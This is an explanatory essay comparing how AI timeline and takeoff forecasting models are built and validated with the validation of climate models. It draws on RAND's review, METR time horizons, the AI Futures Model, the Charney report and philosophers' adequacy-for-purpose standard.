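# AI Timeline and Takeoff Models Compared with Validated Climate Models

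## What climate models, AI timeline models and takeoff models compute

Climate models calculate how the Earth's temperature, rainfall, winds and ice respond to greenhouse gases and other influences. AI timeline models estimate when AI will reach a stated capability, such as doing all the programming at a leading AI company. Takeoff models estimate how fast AI will improve after that, as it does a growing share of AI research. Governments have used climate projections in their planning for decades. The AI models are much newer, but they already influence what companies, investors and officials expect.

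In April 2026, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reviewed the methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that single teams or individuals had built most of the influential models, and that outsiders had not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. They asked for "adversarial scrutiny comparable to that applied in climate modeling", which means challenging a model's core assumptions, publishing how much its output changes when an input changes, and checking its predictions against events. They judged that AGI forecasting currently resembles early climate projection more than a mature field. Language models drafted most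 of the report's text, under human direction and checking. The report is a synthesis with no new measurements, so its case for more scrutiny rests on the reasons it gives.

### General circulation models

The most detailed climate models are general circulation models (GCMs). A GCM divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and solves equations for the motion, energy and water in each box, in short time steps. Some processes, such as cloud formation, are too small for the grid or too poorly understood to compute directly, so modellers replace them with simplified formulas called parameterisations, whose constants are uncertain. Tuning means adjusting such constants until the model's output matches chosen observations.

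The main input to a run is forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance that comes from outside the climate system, measured in watts per square metre. Sources of forcing include added CO2, volcanic eruptions and changes in the Sun. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) uses 3.7 watts per square metre for a doubling of CO2. Given a path of forcing over time, a GCM simulates the climate box by box and year by year.

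Researchers often condense that output into one number, climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) glossary, *AR6 WGI AnnexVII*, distinguishes this from the transient response, which is the warming when CO2 doubles, around year 70, in an idealised run where it rises by 1% a year. The transient response is smaller because the deep ocean is still taking up heat. The simple models of the early 1970s mostly took sensitivity as an input, whereas a GCM computes it. Its size depends largely on feedbacks, in which one change causes a second that strengthens or weakens the first. For example, warming melts ice, and the darker surface underneath absorbs more sunlight and warms further.

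In the IPCC's usage, a GCM run for the year 2100 is a projection. It estimates what the climate will do if emissions take a stated path. A climate prediction starts from a particular state of the climate and estimates what will actually happen over a period such as a season or a decade. In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published three emissions paths, one high, one middle and one with drastic cuts. They thought the middle path was perhaps the most plausible, but the physics in the model did not depend on which path emissions took. A projection can therefore differ from the observed climate for two unrelated reasons. The physics may be wrong, or people may emit more or less than the scenario assumed. Hausfather and colleagues argue that a fair test has to separate the two.

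A hindcast is a model run over a past period whose outcome is already known. It is a useful check but weaker than it looks, because modellers may have tuned the model to some of the same observations. Skill is how much better a forecast does than a simple baseline, such as assuming no change. A common score is one minus the ratio of the model's error to the baseline's error. Suppose the world warms by 0.20°C in a decade and a model had projected 0.25°C. The model's error is 0.05°C and the no-change baseline's error is 0.20°C, so the skill is 0.75. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one with the same error as the baseline scores 0.

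### AI timeline models

AI timeline models use trends in compute, software efficiency and the measured abilities of successive AI systems. Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to build and run AI, along with the data centres and electricity they need. The modeller also has to decide what level of compute or ability would be enough for the milestone in question. Older models based that level on estimates of the human brain's computing power. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has a combined timeline and takeoff model called the *AI Futures Model*. Its December 2025 version bases the level on AI performance on programming tasks.

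An AI timeline model produces a spread of possible dates when the modeller runs it many times with different parameter values. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a deliberately simpler model with eight. Data determine only some of the values in the AI Futures Model, and its makers call the rest "intuitive guesses". Their published forecast may also differ from the model's output. Eli Lifland, one of the makers, moved the median date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for training data shortages that it leaves out.

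A main quantity in AI timeline and takeoff models is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in software efficiency. If a developer trains a new system with four times the computation of the last one, and better methods get twice as much out of each unit, effective compute rises eightfold. The AI Futures Project pointed out in a mid-2026 update that nobody can calculate effective compute without first choosing a way to measure capability, because "twice as efficient" means reaching the same capability with half the computation.

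The usual choice has been the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long a human expert needs for each. It then tests an AI system on them, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the system succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled about every seven months. A system with an eight-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take an expert a working day, and it may need far less than a day to do so. The name misleads people into thinking the horizon is how long an AI can work unattended, which *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out is wrong. METR's collection also has few tasks hard enough to test the newest systems, so *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's own rule and leaves systems with horizons above 16 hours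 out of its trend line.

### Takeoff models and written scenarios

A takeoff model needs a starting point, which for the AI Futures Project is the Automated Coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model then needs estimates of how much automated coding speeds up research, how much compute is available for experiments, how good AI is at choosing which experiments to run, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. These estimates determine the strength of a feedback loop in which better AI does better research and so produces better AI.

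The output is the time between milestones. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the shortest time is a few months, while in the slowest cases the loop fades out and further progress depends on additional compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the project's estimate as 1.5 years at full speed, from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

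Both kinds of AI model use estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. An uplift of 2 means people do the same work in half the time. Estimates of present uplift vary widely with the method. Sarma and colleagues recount a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A later METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff at the AI company Anthropic, surveyed in April 2026, estimated their own uplift at about 4 on average. These results do not strictly conflict, because the tools had improved in the meantime. Still, the 2025 trial is a reason for caution about self-reports like those in the Anthropic survey.

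*AI 2027* is a written scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors. It tells a dated story of AI development with two alternative endings. They used numerical forecasts for parts of it and their own judgment for the rest. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Lifland said they aimed to make the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They accepted that each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true exactly as written.

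| | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| GCM | A path of forcing; physical equations; parameterisations with tuned constants | Simulated temperature, rain, wind and ice across a grid, over time |
| AI timeline model | Trends in compute, software efficiency and AI ability; a threshold for the milestone | A range of dates for the milestone, with probabilities |
| Takeoff model | A starting capability; compute and labour for research; the strength of the feedback loop | A range of times between one milestone and the next |
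| Written scenario | Numerical forecasts; the authors' judgment | One dated story, sometimes with alternative endings |

Until 2026 the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and its forecasters made different assumptions about this. In its mid-2026 update, the project made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, which brings them closer to projections. If a government slows the work and the milestone comes late, the delay alone will not show that the model was wrong.

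### Three questions behind one date

A headline such as "AGI by 2030" conflates three questions: when a capability arrives, how fast progress goes afterwards, and when society changes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, addressed only the first question when he moved the median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first-quarter update of 2026.

Sarma and colleagues compare two definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls takeoff slow if it takes decades or longer and fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even the four-year doubling would be unprecedented. If AI went from human level to superintelligence within days inside one company,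 before anyone outside could use it, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition but could not yet be classified by Christiano's.

The history of older technologies suggests long delays between adoption and wider economic effects. Electricity took two to four decades after its first adoption to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a service takes far less work than reorganising a factory or a hospital around it. Sarma and colleagues place a separate stage, deployment, between when a capability first exists and when it has wider effects, and they warn against assuming that the old delays will hold for AI. They add that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

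Forecasters also define "AGI" differently. Some mean AI that can do most economically valuable work, while others set a much higher bar and mean AI that matches or beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. "Transformative AI" refers instead to the effect on the world, often a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasting platforms have to settle each question by a test that someone can check, which tends to narrow the target and bring the date forward. The median on one such platform, Metaculus, was about 2033 in early 2026.

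Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data reach very different conclusions about timelines. For both AI and climate, the evidence that could narrow such differences includes theory, tests against past and later data, and agreement among independently built models. Where this evidence falls short, forecasters turn to expert judgment and scenarios, and hostile reviewers show how much of the result holds up.

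## Two standards for validating a model: truth and adequacy for a purpose

When people call a model "validated", they may mean that it describes the world truly, or only that it is adequate for a particular purpose. Philosophers of science have explained why no model of a system as complicated as the climate could meet the standard of truth. Some models are adequate for some purposes, so adequacy is the more useful standard for comparing climate models with AI timeline and takeoff models.

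### Why a match with data does not prove a model right

In the 1980s and early 1990s, American agencies used computer models to judge whether nuclear waste would stay safely buried at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can establish this for a model of any natural system.

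Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as arithmetic, the premises contain everything that bears on the conclusion, so proof is possible. Everyday statements are open. Suppose an author promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the author goes out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere, but it didn't cover everything that could affect the outcome. Models of groundwater or climate are incomplete too. Scientists have measurements from only some places, averaging over a grid box loses the variation within it, and the measurements depend on assumptions about the instruments. A programmer can check the code against a problem that has an exact solution, but this tests only the mathematics, and the equations may still be wrong about the world.

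A match with observations does not prove that a model is right. A correct model's output would match the data, but a wrong model's output can match it too. Inferring from the match that the model is right is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. In the same way, if an author stays home to revise a paper whenever it rains, finding the author at home revising does not prove that it is raining, because the author may also do this on a sunny day.

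Different models can fit the same data, so scientists have to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity. AI forecasters have this problem with time horizons. METR extends the past trend with a constant doubling time, while the AI Futures Project favours a curve whose doubling time shrinks. The project bases its choice on where the curve has to end rather than on how well it fits the data so far. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the time horizon should reach infinity at some point.

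A wrong model can also match observations because its errors cancel. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2019) reports in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* that Mitchell's 1970 model predicted later warming quite accurately, although it made the climate too sensitive and underestimated the forcing. Suppose, for illustration, that the true transient response is 1.5°C, forcing has reached half the level for doubled CO2, and warming is proportional to forcing. The world has then warmed by 0.75°C. A model with a transient response of 3°C, run with half the true forcing, also gives 0.75°C. But when it is run with the correct forcing for a full doubling, it projects 3°C, twice the true figure.

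Hydrologists sometimes tune a model to one part of their data and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues say that the model usually fails this test and the modellers adjust it again, so the held-back data become part of the tuning. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". Even a model that matches past data well may later fail, because small input errors can grow over time and the system itself can change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared hydrological models' forecasts with later events. None of the five models had predicted accurately, and several modellers had tuned to records too short to cover the range of natural conditions. Projections of global temperature have a much better record, so these five cases do not show that every model of an open system will fail.

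A match with observations can partly confirm a model. The more numerous and varied the matches, the more likely the model's account is sound. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but often not whether the fault is in the main idea or a supporting assumption. Oreskes and colleagues thought models were most useful for exploring "what if" questions, finding where more data would help most, and challenging accepted ideas. They expected the same limits on proof to apply to many models in economics and artificial intelligence.

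### Testing a claim about a job

The philosopher Wendy Parker goes further and doubts that a model is the right thing to confirm. Climate modellers know that parts of their models are false because they put the simplifications there. Elisabeth Lloyd, another philosopher, had argued that matches with data confirm climate models. In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), Parker replied that these matches may instead confirm hypotheses about what the models are adequate for. Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020) adds a practical reason. People who think that data have confirmed "the model" may trust everything it computes, including results that its simplifications distort.

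The hypothesis to test has the form "this model can do job P for user U within error E". It should also state how and in what circumstances the user will apply the model. One of Parker's examples is a model that American hurricane forecasters use to predict whether the sea will exceed set danger levels at particular places within 48 hours. The model is adequate if forecasters who use it in their usual way, under the usual conditions, are very likely to get the answer right. How likely they must be depends partly on what is at stake. The same model could be inadequate for forecasters with poorer starting data, and a more accurate one could be useless if it took three days to run.

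Evidence for or against such a hypothesis can come from the model's construction. For example, a climate model that represents the ocean as a motionless slab cannot show how currents will change, and evaluators can know this without data. They can also test the model's components separately, or test the whole model directly on a sample of the uses in question. A direct test is often impossible. Testing whether a model predicts the spread of radioactive material from a reactor would require an accident, and at most one emissions scenario will ever occur. Evaluators then have to test indirectly, for example on the spread of other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor is among hills, success there only weakly supports the hypothesis.

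The strength of a test depends on how easily an inadequate model could pass it. Suppose an adequate model would pass 90% of the time and an inadequate one 60% of the time. Someone who started at even odds should put the probability of adequacy at 60% after a pass. If the modeller had tuned the model to the test data, an inadequate model might pass 85% of the time, and the probability would rise only to about 51%. Some climate scientists would exclude data used for tuning from the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* describes Frisch's moderate position that a match obtained by tuning counts for less, mainly because it is weaker evidence that the model represents the underlying processes correctly.

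It is also hard to say how closely a model should match the past. A model might project warming to within half a degree because all its errors are small, or because larger errors offset each other. A simplification that works at today's CO2 level may work less well at a higher one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, climate scientists therefore tend to reach only modest conclusions about what their models are adequate for, and rarely quantify the expected error.

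### One climate model, two jobs

A government might want to know how much the world will warm by the end of the century, accurately enough to tell a low emissions path from a high one. It could use a GCM with atmospheric grid boxes about 100 km across, a typical size according to Parker's book *Climate Science* (2024). The model is well suited to this purpose because global mean temperature depends largely on the planet's energy balance, the physics of which is well understood. The IPCC, which combines such models with other evidence, projects that 2081–2100 will be 0.2–1.0°C warmer than 1995–2014 on a low path and 2.4–4.8°C warmer on a high one. These ranges do not overlap, so the government can tell the paths apart despite the remaining error. That error would be too large for a user who needed the high-path figure to within 0.2°C.

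An engineer designing a flood wall for a valley 10 km wide and 30 km long might need to know the change in heavy summer rain to within 10%. The valley covers 3% of the model's 10,000-square-kilometre grid box. The model gives one average for the whole box, smooths out the ridges that determine where rain falls, and uses parameterisations for the clouds. Its success with global temperature is very little evidence that it can predict the valley's rainfall this accurately. The engineer could add a finer regional model or correct the output with local rain gauges, but either would be a new method that needs its own test.

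A model that performs well overall still needs to be tested for its specific purpose, even when that purpose is projecting global temperature. When modelling groups ran their newest GCMs for the IPCC's 2021 report, many of the models did well on the usual comparisons with past climate but projected implausibly strong warming. Researchers then checked them against the temperature trend from 1981 to 2017, a period when greenhouse gases changed significantly and other influences did not. Many of these "hot models" did poorly. For global temperature, the IPCC relied on studies that gave such models less weight or none, but for most other quantities it still weighted all models equally. Parker presents this as a limited move towards judging models by purpose.

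### Objections to the standard

A modeller could abuse the adequacy-for-purpose standard by choosing a job that the model already does well. Oreskes and colleagues raised this problem in 1994. When the hydrologist C. F. Tsang suggested changing a performance criterion if uncertain data made it impossible to meet, they asked who decides what is acceptable. They also criticised researchers who called a waste-site model adequate if it served to show compliance with federal rules, since the rules themselves might be inadequate. Parker's advice carries some of this risk. When nobody can tell whether a model is adequate for a hard job, Parker suggests looking for evidence that it can do an easier one that is also of interest. This is sound if nobody counts success at the easier job as evidence that the model can do the harder one. It also helps to fix the job and the permitted error before the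 test, as some engineers do, and to have the user set them instead of the modeller.

Another objection is that a model's success in one use need not carry over to the next. Parker agrees, and regards this as a reason to specify the use when evaluating a model. Past success supports a new use only to the extent that the two uses are similar in relevant ways, and that similarity has to be argued for. If an AI timeline model forecast time horizons well for two years while people still did most of the research, that success would be weaker evidence that it can forecast a takeoff, in which AI does most of the research.

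The philosopher Joel Katzav thinks the adequacy standard is too demanding for climate models, because evaluators will seldom know whether a model can predict long-term change within a stated error. Katzav would ask only whether a model's results are real possibilities, meaning roughly that there is no good reason to think they could not happen. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and that adequacy for it is easier to judge. If no one can test whether a model is adequate for any useful purpose, Parker thinks the problem is limited knowledge rather than the standard.

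Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case in microbiome research to argue that the adequacy-for-purpose standard can work badly when different people produce and use the data. Wallis discusses models of data, but published AI forecasts have a similar problem. Forecasters cannot know everyone who will rely on a date, or how much error each user can tolerate. They can say which uses they have tested the forecast for, but anyone with a different use needs further evidence.

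### The AI modellers' own purpose

The AI Futures Project says its model is meant to help its forecasters weigh the many considerations behind their views "transparently and explicitly" instead of in their heads. Readers can then see which arguments and trends matter most to the forecasters, and can replace any guess they reject. The model can serve this purpose without accurate dates.

Researchers could test this now by giving one group of readers the model and its documentation, and another group a written argument for the same forecast. Both groups would say which assumptions matter most and how the forecasters' date would change if, for example, compute grew more slowly. The model would be adequate for this purpose if its readers did better by a margin set in advance. The test should also cover the forecasters' adjustments to the model's output. Lifland has published a list of the adjustments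 considered, so readers have some chance of following them.

Passing the test would show that the forecasters had made their reasoning clear, but the reasoning could still be wrong. The AI Futures Project also hopes that modelling will give people a better sense of what is likely. Meeting that aim requires evidence about AI progress itself, and how much evidence depends on what the model is used for.

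### Five jobs for AI models

Governments and companies might want to use AI timeline and takeoff models for at least five purposes. From roughly easiest to hardest, these are showing that fast progress is possible, ranking inputs by importance, setting triggers for review, estimating a median date for a milestone, and estimating the probability of a takeoff within a year.

To show that fast progress is possible, a model needs only one run in which it happens, provided the run's assumptions do not conflict with anything known. The evidence would be that specialists in chips, energy, training data and AI research had searched seriously for such a conflict and found none. They would have to examine the assumptions together, since 33 parameters can each have a defensible value and still be impossible in combination. The dates in the run do not need to be accurate. Some critics of this approach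 in climate science say that a list of possibilities without their likelihoods gives decision makers too little help.

Ranking inputs means finding out whether, for example, a cut in compute would slow progress more than a cut in research staff. A model could be years out on its dates and still rank the inputs correctly. The ranking should stay the same when the modeller varies the uncertain parameters and when other teams build models with different equations. It should also match what happens when a real company runs short of one input. Parker describes a comparable use of a model in the Netherlands, where Haasnoot and colleagues used a fast model of the Rhine delta to screen and rank water policies up to 2100. They checked whether changes to the model's dikes reduced flood damage by amounts that experts found plausible. That check is weaker than a comparison with real interventions, and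 it cannot show how much an input matters if the model omits it. The December 2025 AI Futures Model, for example, omitted shortages of training data.

A trigger is a measurable level, such as an uplift of 2 across a company's research staff, at which a company or government agrees to review its plans. The model is used to choose a level that gives enough warning. The Dutch team had a similar need, and checked whether their model put past lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds at which serious damage begins. For AI, evaluators would need a measurement that different methods agree on, and estimates of uplift do not yet agree. They would also need a record of earlier, smaller thresholds, showing how often the expected change followed, how often it came without warning, and how much time there was to act. More error is acceptable in a trigger than in a date, because a false alarm may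 lead only to an unnecessary review.

A model's median date for a milestone is the date by which it gives the milestone a 50% chance of happening. One outcome hardly tests this, since correct medians will be too early half the time and too late the other half. Evaluators would need many forecasts of clearly defined milestones. About half the events should come before their medians, most misses should be within the user's permitted error, and the forecasts should do better than a simple extended trend. Ten milestones may provide far fewer than ten independent tests, because one slowdown in chip production could delay them all. A user should also check how far the date moves when the makers revise the model. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median for the full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because of improvements to the model rather than new data.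 That shift would matter a great deal to someone planning for the next two years, but less to someone deciding whether AI deserves attention at all.

The probability of a takeoff within a year is the hardest to test. In December 2025, with Lifland's parameter values, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder in under a year, and Lifland raised this to 30%. Forecasters usually test such figures by checking whether events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, but this takeoff can happen at most once, and the result would come too late for anyone who had to prepare. A takeoff within a year would favour a forecast of 30% over one of 10% by three to one, while a slower one or none at all would favour the 10% forecast by only nine to seven.

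The evidence for this job would therefore have to be indirect. Researchers could measure how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments, since the balance between these largely decides whether the model produces a fast takeoff. They would need such measurements from companies where AI already does much of the research, and reasons to think that the results would still hold when AI does all of it. Different plausible equations should also give similar probabilities. Kokotajlo called the December 2025 version the best existing model of the subject, but trusted it less on takeoff speeds than on timelines. The best available model may still be inadequate, as the statistician Leonard Smith argued about climate simulations in *When Might a Climate Model Prove Fit-for-Purpose?* (2009). Smith did not question the simulations' scientific value, but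 thought it hard to justify the claim that numbers from "the best available model" are always of value for decisions.

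## How much of a climate model is physical law

Much of the confidence in climate models comes from equations that physicists had tested long before anyone used them to project warming. Most of the uncertainty about climate sensitivity comes from the processes in a GCM that those equations do not cover.

### The equations and the grid

A GCM stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind for each box of its grid, and similar quantities for the ocean. At every time step it updates them using four conservation laws. Conservation of momentum is Newton's second law applied to a fluid, so pressure differences, friction, gravity and the Earth's rotation determine how the wind changes. Conservation of mass means that air leaving one box has to enter another. Conservation of energy means that a box warms only if it gains more energy than it loses. Conservation of water means that water can evaporate,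 move, condense or fall as rain, but the total amount stays the same. These laws are linked. For example, a kilogram of vapour releases about 2,500 kilojoules when it condenses, and this heat makes the air rise, which changes the wind.

A GCM also calculates radiative transfer, which is how sunlight and infrared radiation pass through the air. Each gas absorbs and emits at particular wavelengths, which physicists measure in the laboratory. In 1979, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* put the forcing from doubled CO2 at about 4 watts per square metre, accurate to within 25%. Several calculation methods gave this value, and researchers had tested them against laboratory measurements and, indirectly, against satellite data. A cruder calculation published the same year gave 6 to 8 watts, so an accurate result required careful calculation as well as knowledge of the physical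 law.

Calculating radiation separately at every wavelength would take a GCM too long, so GCMs use a faster approximation, which researchers can check against a full calculation. *Re-Examining the First Climate Models* (Kluft, Dacie and colleagues, 2019) found that one widely used scheme gave heating rates within 0.1°C a day of the full calculation in the troposphere, the lowest 10 to 15 km of the atmosphere.

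The size of a model's grid boxes also limits what it can simulate directly. One of the GCMs that the National Research Council examined had boxes about 500 km across, and another had boxes of 10° of longitude by 8° of latitude, or roughly 1,100 by 900 km at the equator. Storm clouds, showers and turbulence are too small to simulate directly even with modern boxes of about 100 km.

### The warming from doubled CO2

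One equation captures the energy balance of the whole planet:

C dT/dt = F − kT

F is the forcing, and T is the warming since the forcing began. The feedback parameter k is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, in watts per square metre. C is the heat needed to warm the planet by one degree, per square metre of its surface, and most of that heat goes into the ocean. When CO2 doubles, F is about 3.7 watts per square metre and T is initially zero, so the planet gains heat. As the planet warms, it radiates more, and the warming stops when kT equals F, so the final warming is F/k.

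If only temperature changed, k would be about 3.2 and the final warming would be 3.7/3.2, or about 1.2°C. *Climate sensitivity from radiative-convective equilibrium* (Jeevanjee, 2023) uses a simpler calculation that treats the Earth as a perfect radiator at −18°C, which makes k 3.75 and gives about 1°C. With k at 1.2, the warming is 3.7/1.2, or about 3.1°C. The forcing is the same in each case, so feedbacks account for the entire difference between 1.2°C and 3.1°C.

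The National Research Council added the main feedbacks one at a time, using a forcing of 4 watts:

| What responds to the warming | k | Final warming |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | about 4 | 1°C |
| Temperature and water vapour | 2.0 | 2°C |
| Temperature, water vapour, snow and ice | 1.7 | 2.4°C |

Water vapour has the largest effect. Warmer air can hold more of it, and it is itself a greenhouse gas.

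Clouds are harder because they both cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat. Low clouds cool it overall, while high, thin ones probably warm it. The National Research Council estimated that 1% more cloud at every level would reduce absorbed sunlight by about 0.9 watts per square meter and heat loss by about 0.5, for a net cooling of 0.4, or a tenth of the forcing from doubled CO2. But the group could not determine from basic laws alone which clouds would increase in a warmer world.

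Because the warming is F divided by k, lowering k changes the warming more than raising it by the same amount. Raising k from 1.2 to 1.6 reduces the warming from 3.1°C to 2.3°C, while lowering it to 0.8 increases the warming to 4.6°C. This is one reason high values of climate sensitivity are difficult to rule out.

The heat capacity, C, affects how long the warming takes but not its final size. With k at 1.2, about 63% of the warming would occur within eight years if the planet were all ocean and only the top 70 metres took up heat. The National Research Council argued that water below this layer could make the effective heat capacity nearly ten times larger and delay the warming by decades.

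### One column of air

In the early 1960s it was not clear that anyone could reliably calculate how much CO2 would warm the climate. In *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*, John Mitchell recounts that the physicist Fritz Möller got wildly different answers in 1963 from small changes in assumptions, and concluded that the theory linking CO2 to climate change "becomes very questionable".

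Möller balanced the heat gained and lost at the surface but overlooked the importance of convection, in which rising air carries heat upwards. Convection ties the surface to the troposphere so closely that they must warm as a unit. *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* (Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy, 2022) explains that the balance that matters for climate sensitivity is therefore the one at the top of the atmosphere, between absorbed sunlight and the heat that escapes to space.

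Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at an American government laboratory, built a model around this balance. A single column of air stood for the global average. Their calculation repeated three steps:

1. It worked out how much radiation the water vapour, CO2 and ozone in each layer absorbed and emitted, using laboratory data.
2. Wherever the temperature fell by more than 6.5°C per kilometre of height, it moved heat upwards until the fall was 6.5°C again.
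3. It adjusted the water vapour to keep relative humidity fixed. Relative humidity is the amount of vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold at that temperature.

The model repeated these steps until the heat leaving the column matched the sunlight it absorbed. Manabe and Wetherald then changed the CO2 concentration and ran the model again.

Only the first step comes directly from physical law. The 6.5°C figure is close to the observed global average, and fixed relative humidity is an assumption. Manabe and Wetherald supported the assumption with observations that relative humidity changes only modestly between summer and winter. Later observations and more detailed models have also supported the assumption.

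The abstract of Manabe and Wetherald's *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (1967) gives a warming of about 2°C for doubled CO2. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021) gives more exact figures. With average cloud cover, the model warmed by 2.36°C when CO2 doubled from 300 to 600 parts per million and cooled by 2.28°C when it halved to 150. Under clear skies, the model warmed by 1.36°C when the amount of water vapour was fixed and by 2.92°C when relative humidity was fixed, so the added vapour roughly doubled the warming.

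Kluft and colleagues repeated the clear-sky calculations with modern radiation code and got 2.65°C and 1.34°C. They then replaced the constant 6.5°C with a rate that changes as moist air warms. Rising air in a warmer climate releases more heat high up, where it escapes to space more easily, so the warming fell from 2.65°C to 2.09°C.

The 1967 estimate of 2.92°C is close to today's central estimate of about 3°C, but partly by luck. According to Jeevanjee and colleagues, the calculation left out cloud and ice feedbacks that increase warming, and errors in its radiation code happened to make up for them. Other single-column models gave lower figures. *Re-examining classical climate models* (Kluft, Dacie and colleagues, 2017) cites one from 1981 that gave as little as 0.79°C, depending on how it treated clouds.

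The pattern of warming and cooling in the 1967 model is better evidence than the closeness of that number. The model's troposphere warmed while the stratosphere above it cooled, because more CO2 high in the atmosphere radiates more heat to space. A brighter Sun would have warmed both. Satellites and other instruments later recorded the stratospheric cooling, though ozone loss caused part of it.

### How the Charney report judged the early GCMs

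The National Research Council's 1979 assessment of CO2 warming is known as the Charney report, after its chairman, the meteorologist Jule Charney. The White House science office had requested it as an independent check on the science. Charney's group relied mainly on five sets of GCM results, three from Manabe's team and two from James Hansen's team at NASA. Only one of the five had been published.

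Manabe's models warmed by about 2°C to 3°C when CO2 doubled, and Hansen's by 3.5°C and 3.9°C. The group looked for physical reasons for the gap. The two teams built their models independently and used different parameterisations for convection. In Manabe's models, convection carried heat and moisture upwards only where the air was saturated and unstable, so too little vapour reached high altitudes. Hansen's models let rising air continue through drier and more stable layers without mixing with the air around it, so clouds rose too high. When Hansen's team tried Manabe's method in a version of their own model, much less vapour and cloud reached the upper levels. Snow and ice also extended too far towards the equator in one of Hansen's models and not far enough in two of Manabe's.

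The group concluded that Hansen's models probably overstated these feedbacks and Manabe's understated them. It took 2°C from Manabe's models as a lower bound and 3.5°C from the more realistic of Hansen's as an upper bound, and its report described both bounds as "at best informed guesses". The group then subtracted 0.5°C at the low end for possible errors and added 1°C at the high end, where the effect of high clouds was especially uncertain. This produced the range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C.

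The famous range was therefore partly expert judgment, though the experts had physical grounds for each adjustment. They had searched for any effect that could make the warming negligible and found none. They did not consider the models at all reliable for regional changes, because two models with similar averages could have very different monsoons.

### What modellers tune

One uncertain constant in a parameterisation is the rate at which surrounding air mixes into a rising cloud. Observations and detailed simulations of small areas narrow the plausible values, but usually leave a range. Modellers mostly adjust the constants that govern clouds and convection. They often aim to balance the sunlight the planet absorbs with the heat it emits, because a model without this balance will drift warmer or colder even without external forcing. They also compare the results with observed temperatures,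 clouds, rainfall and sea ice.

Modelers used to tune a climate model by changing a few constants by hand and running it again. Gavin Schmidt (2024) wrote in *¡AI Caramba!* that by late 2024, several groups were using machine learning to tune their models for CMIP7, the next round of coordinated climate model experiments. They run a GCM many times with different constants, then train a statistical model on the results to find combinations that work well.

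Some modelling groups have published accounts of how they tuned their models, including Schmidt and colleagues in 2017 and Mauritsen and colleagues in 2019. Hausfather and colleagues cite both on the problem of tuned hindcasts. To judge a hindcast, a reader needs to know which observations the modellers used for tuning, and whether these included the warming of the past century.

Even with this freedom, modellers cannot produce any amount of warming they like, because they cannot choose how strongly CO2 absorbs infrared radiation or how much vapour warm air can hold. For a doubling of CO2 to cause only 0.5°C of warming, k, the planet's heat loss per degree, would have to be 7.4, more than twice its value without feedbacks. Clouds or some other process would have to cancel the effect of water vapour and then provide all of that increase. Charney's group looked for such a process and found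 none, and the single-column models show, without a GCM, why substantial warming is likely.

Tuning has much more influence on whether a model's warming estimate is nearer 2°C or 4°C. A modeller can choose cloud constants that reproduce today's cloud cover, but the Charney report warned that this "does not guarantee" the right change in clouds when CO2 rises.

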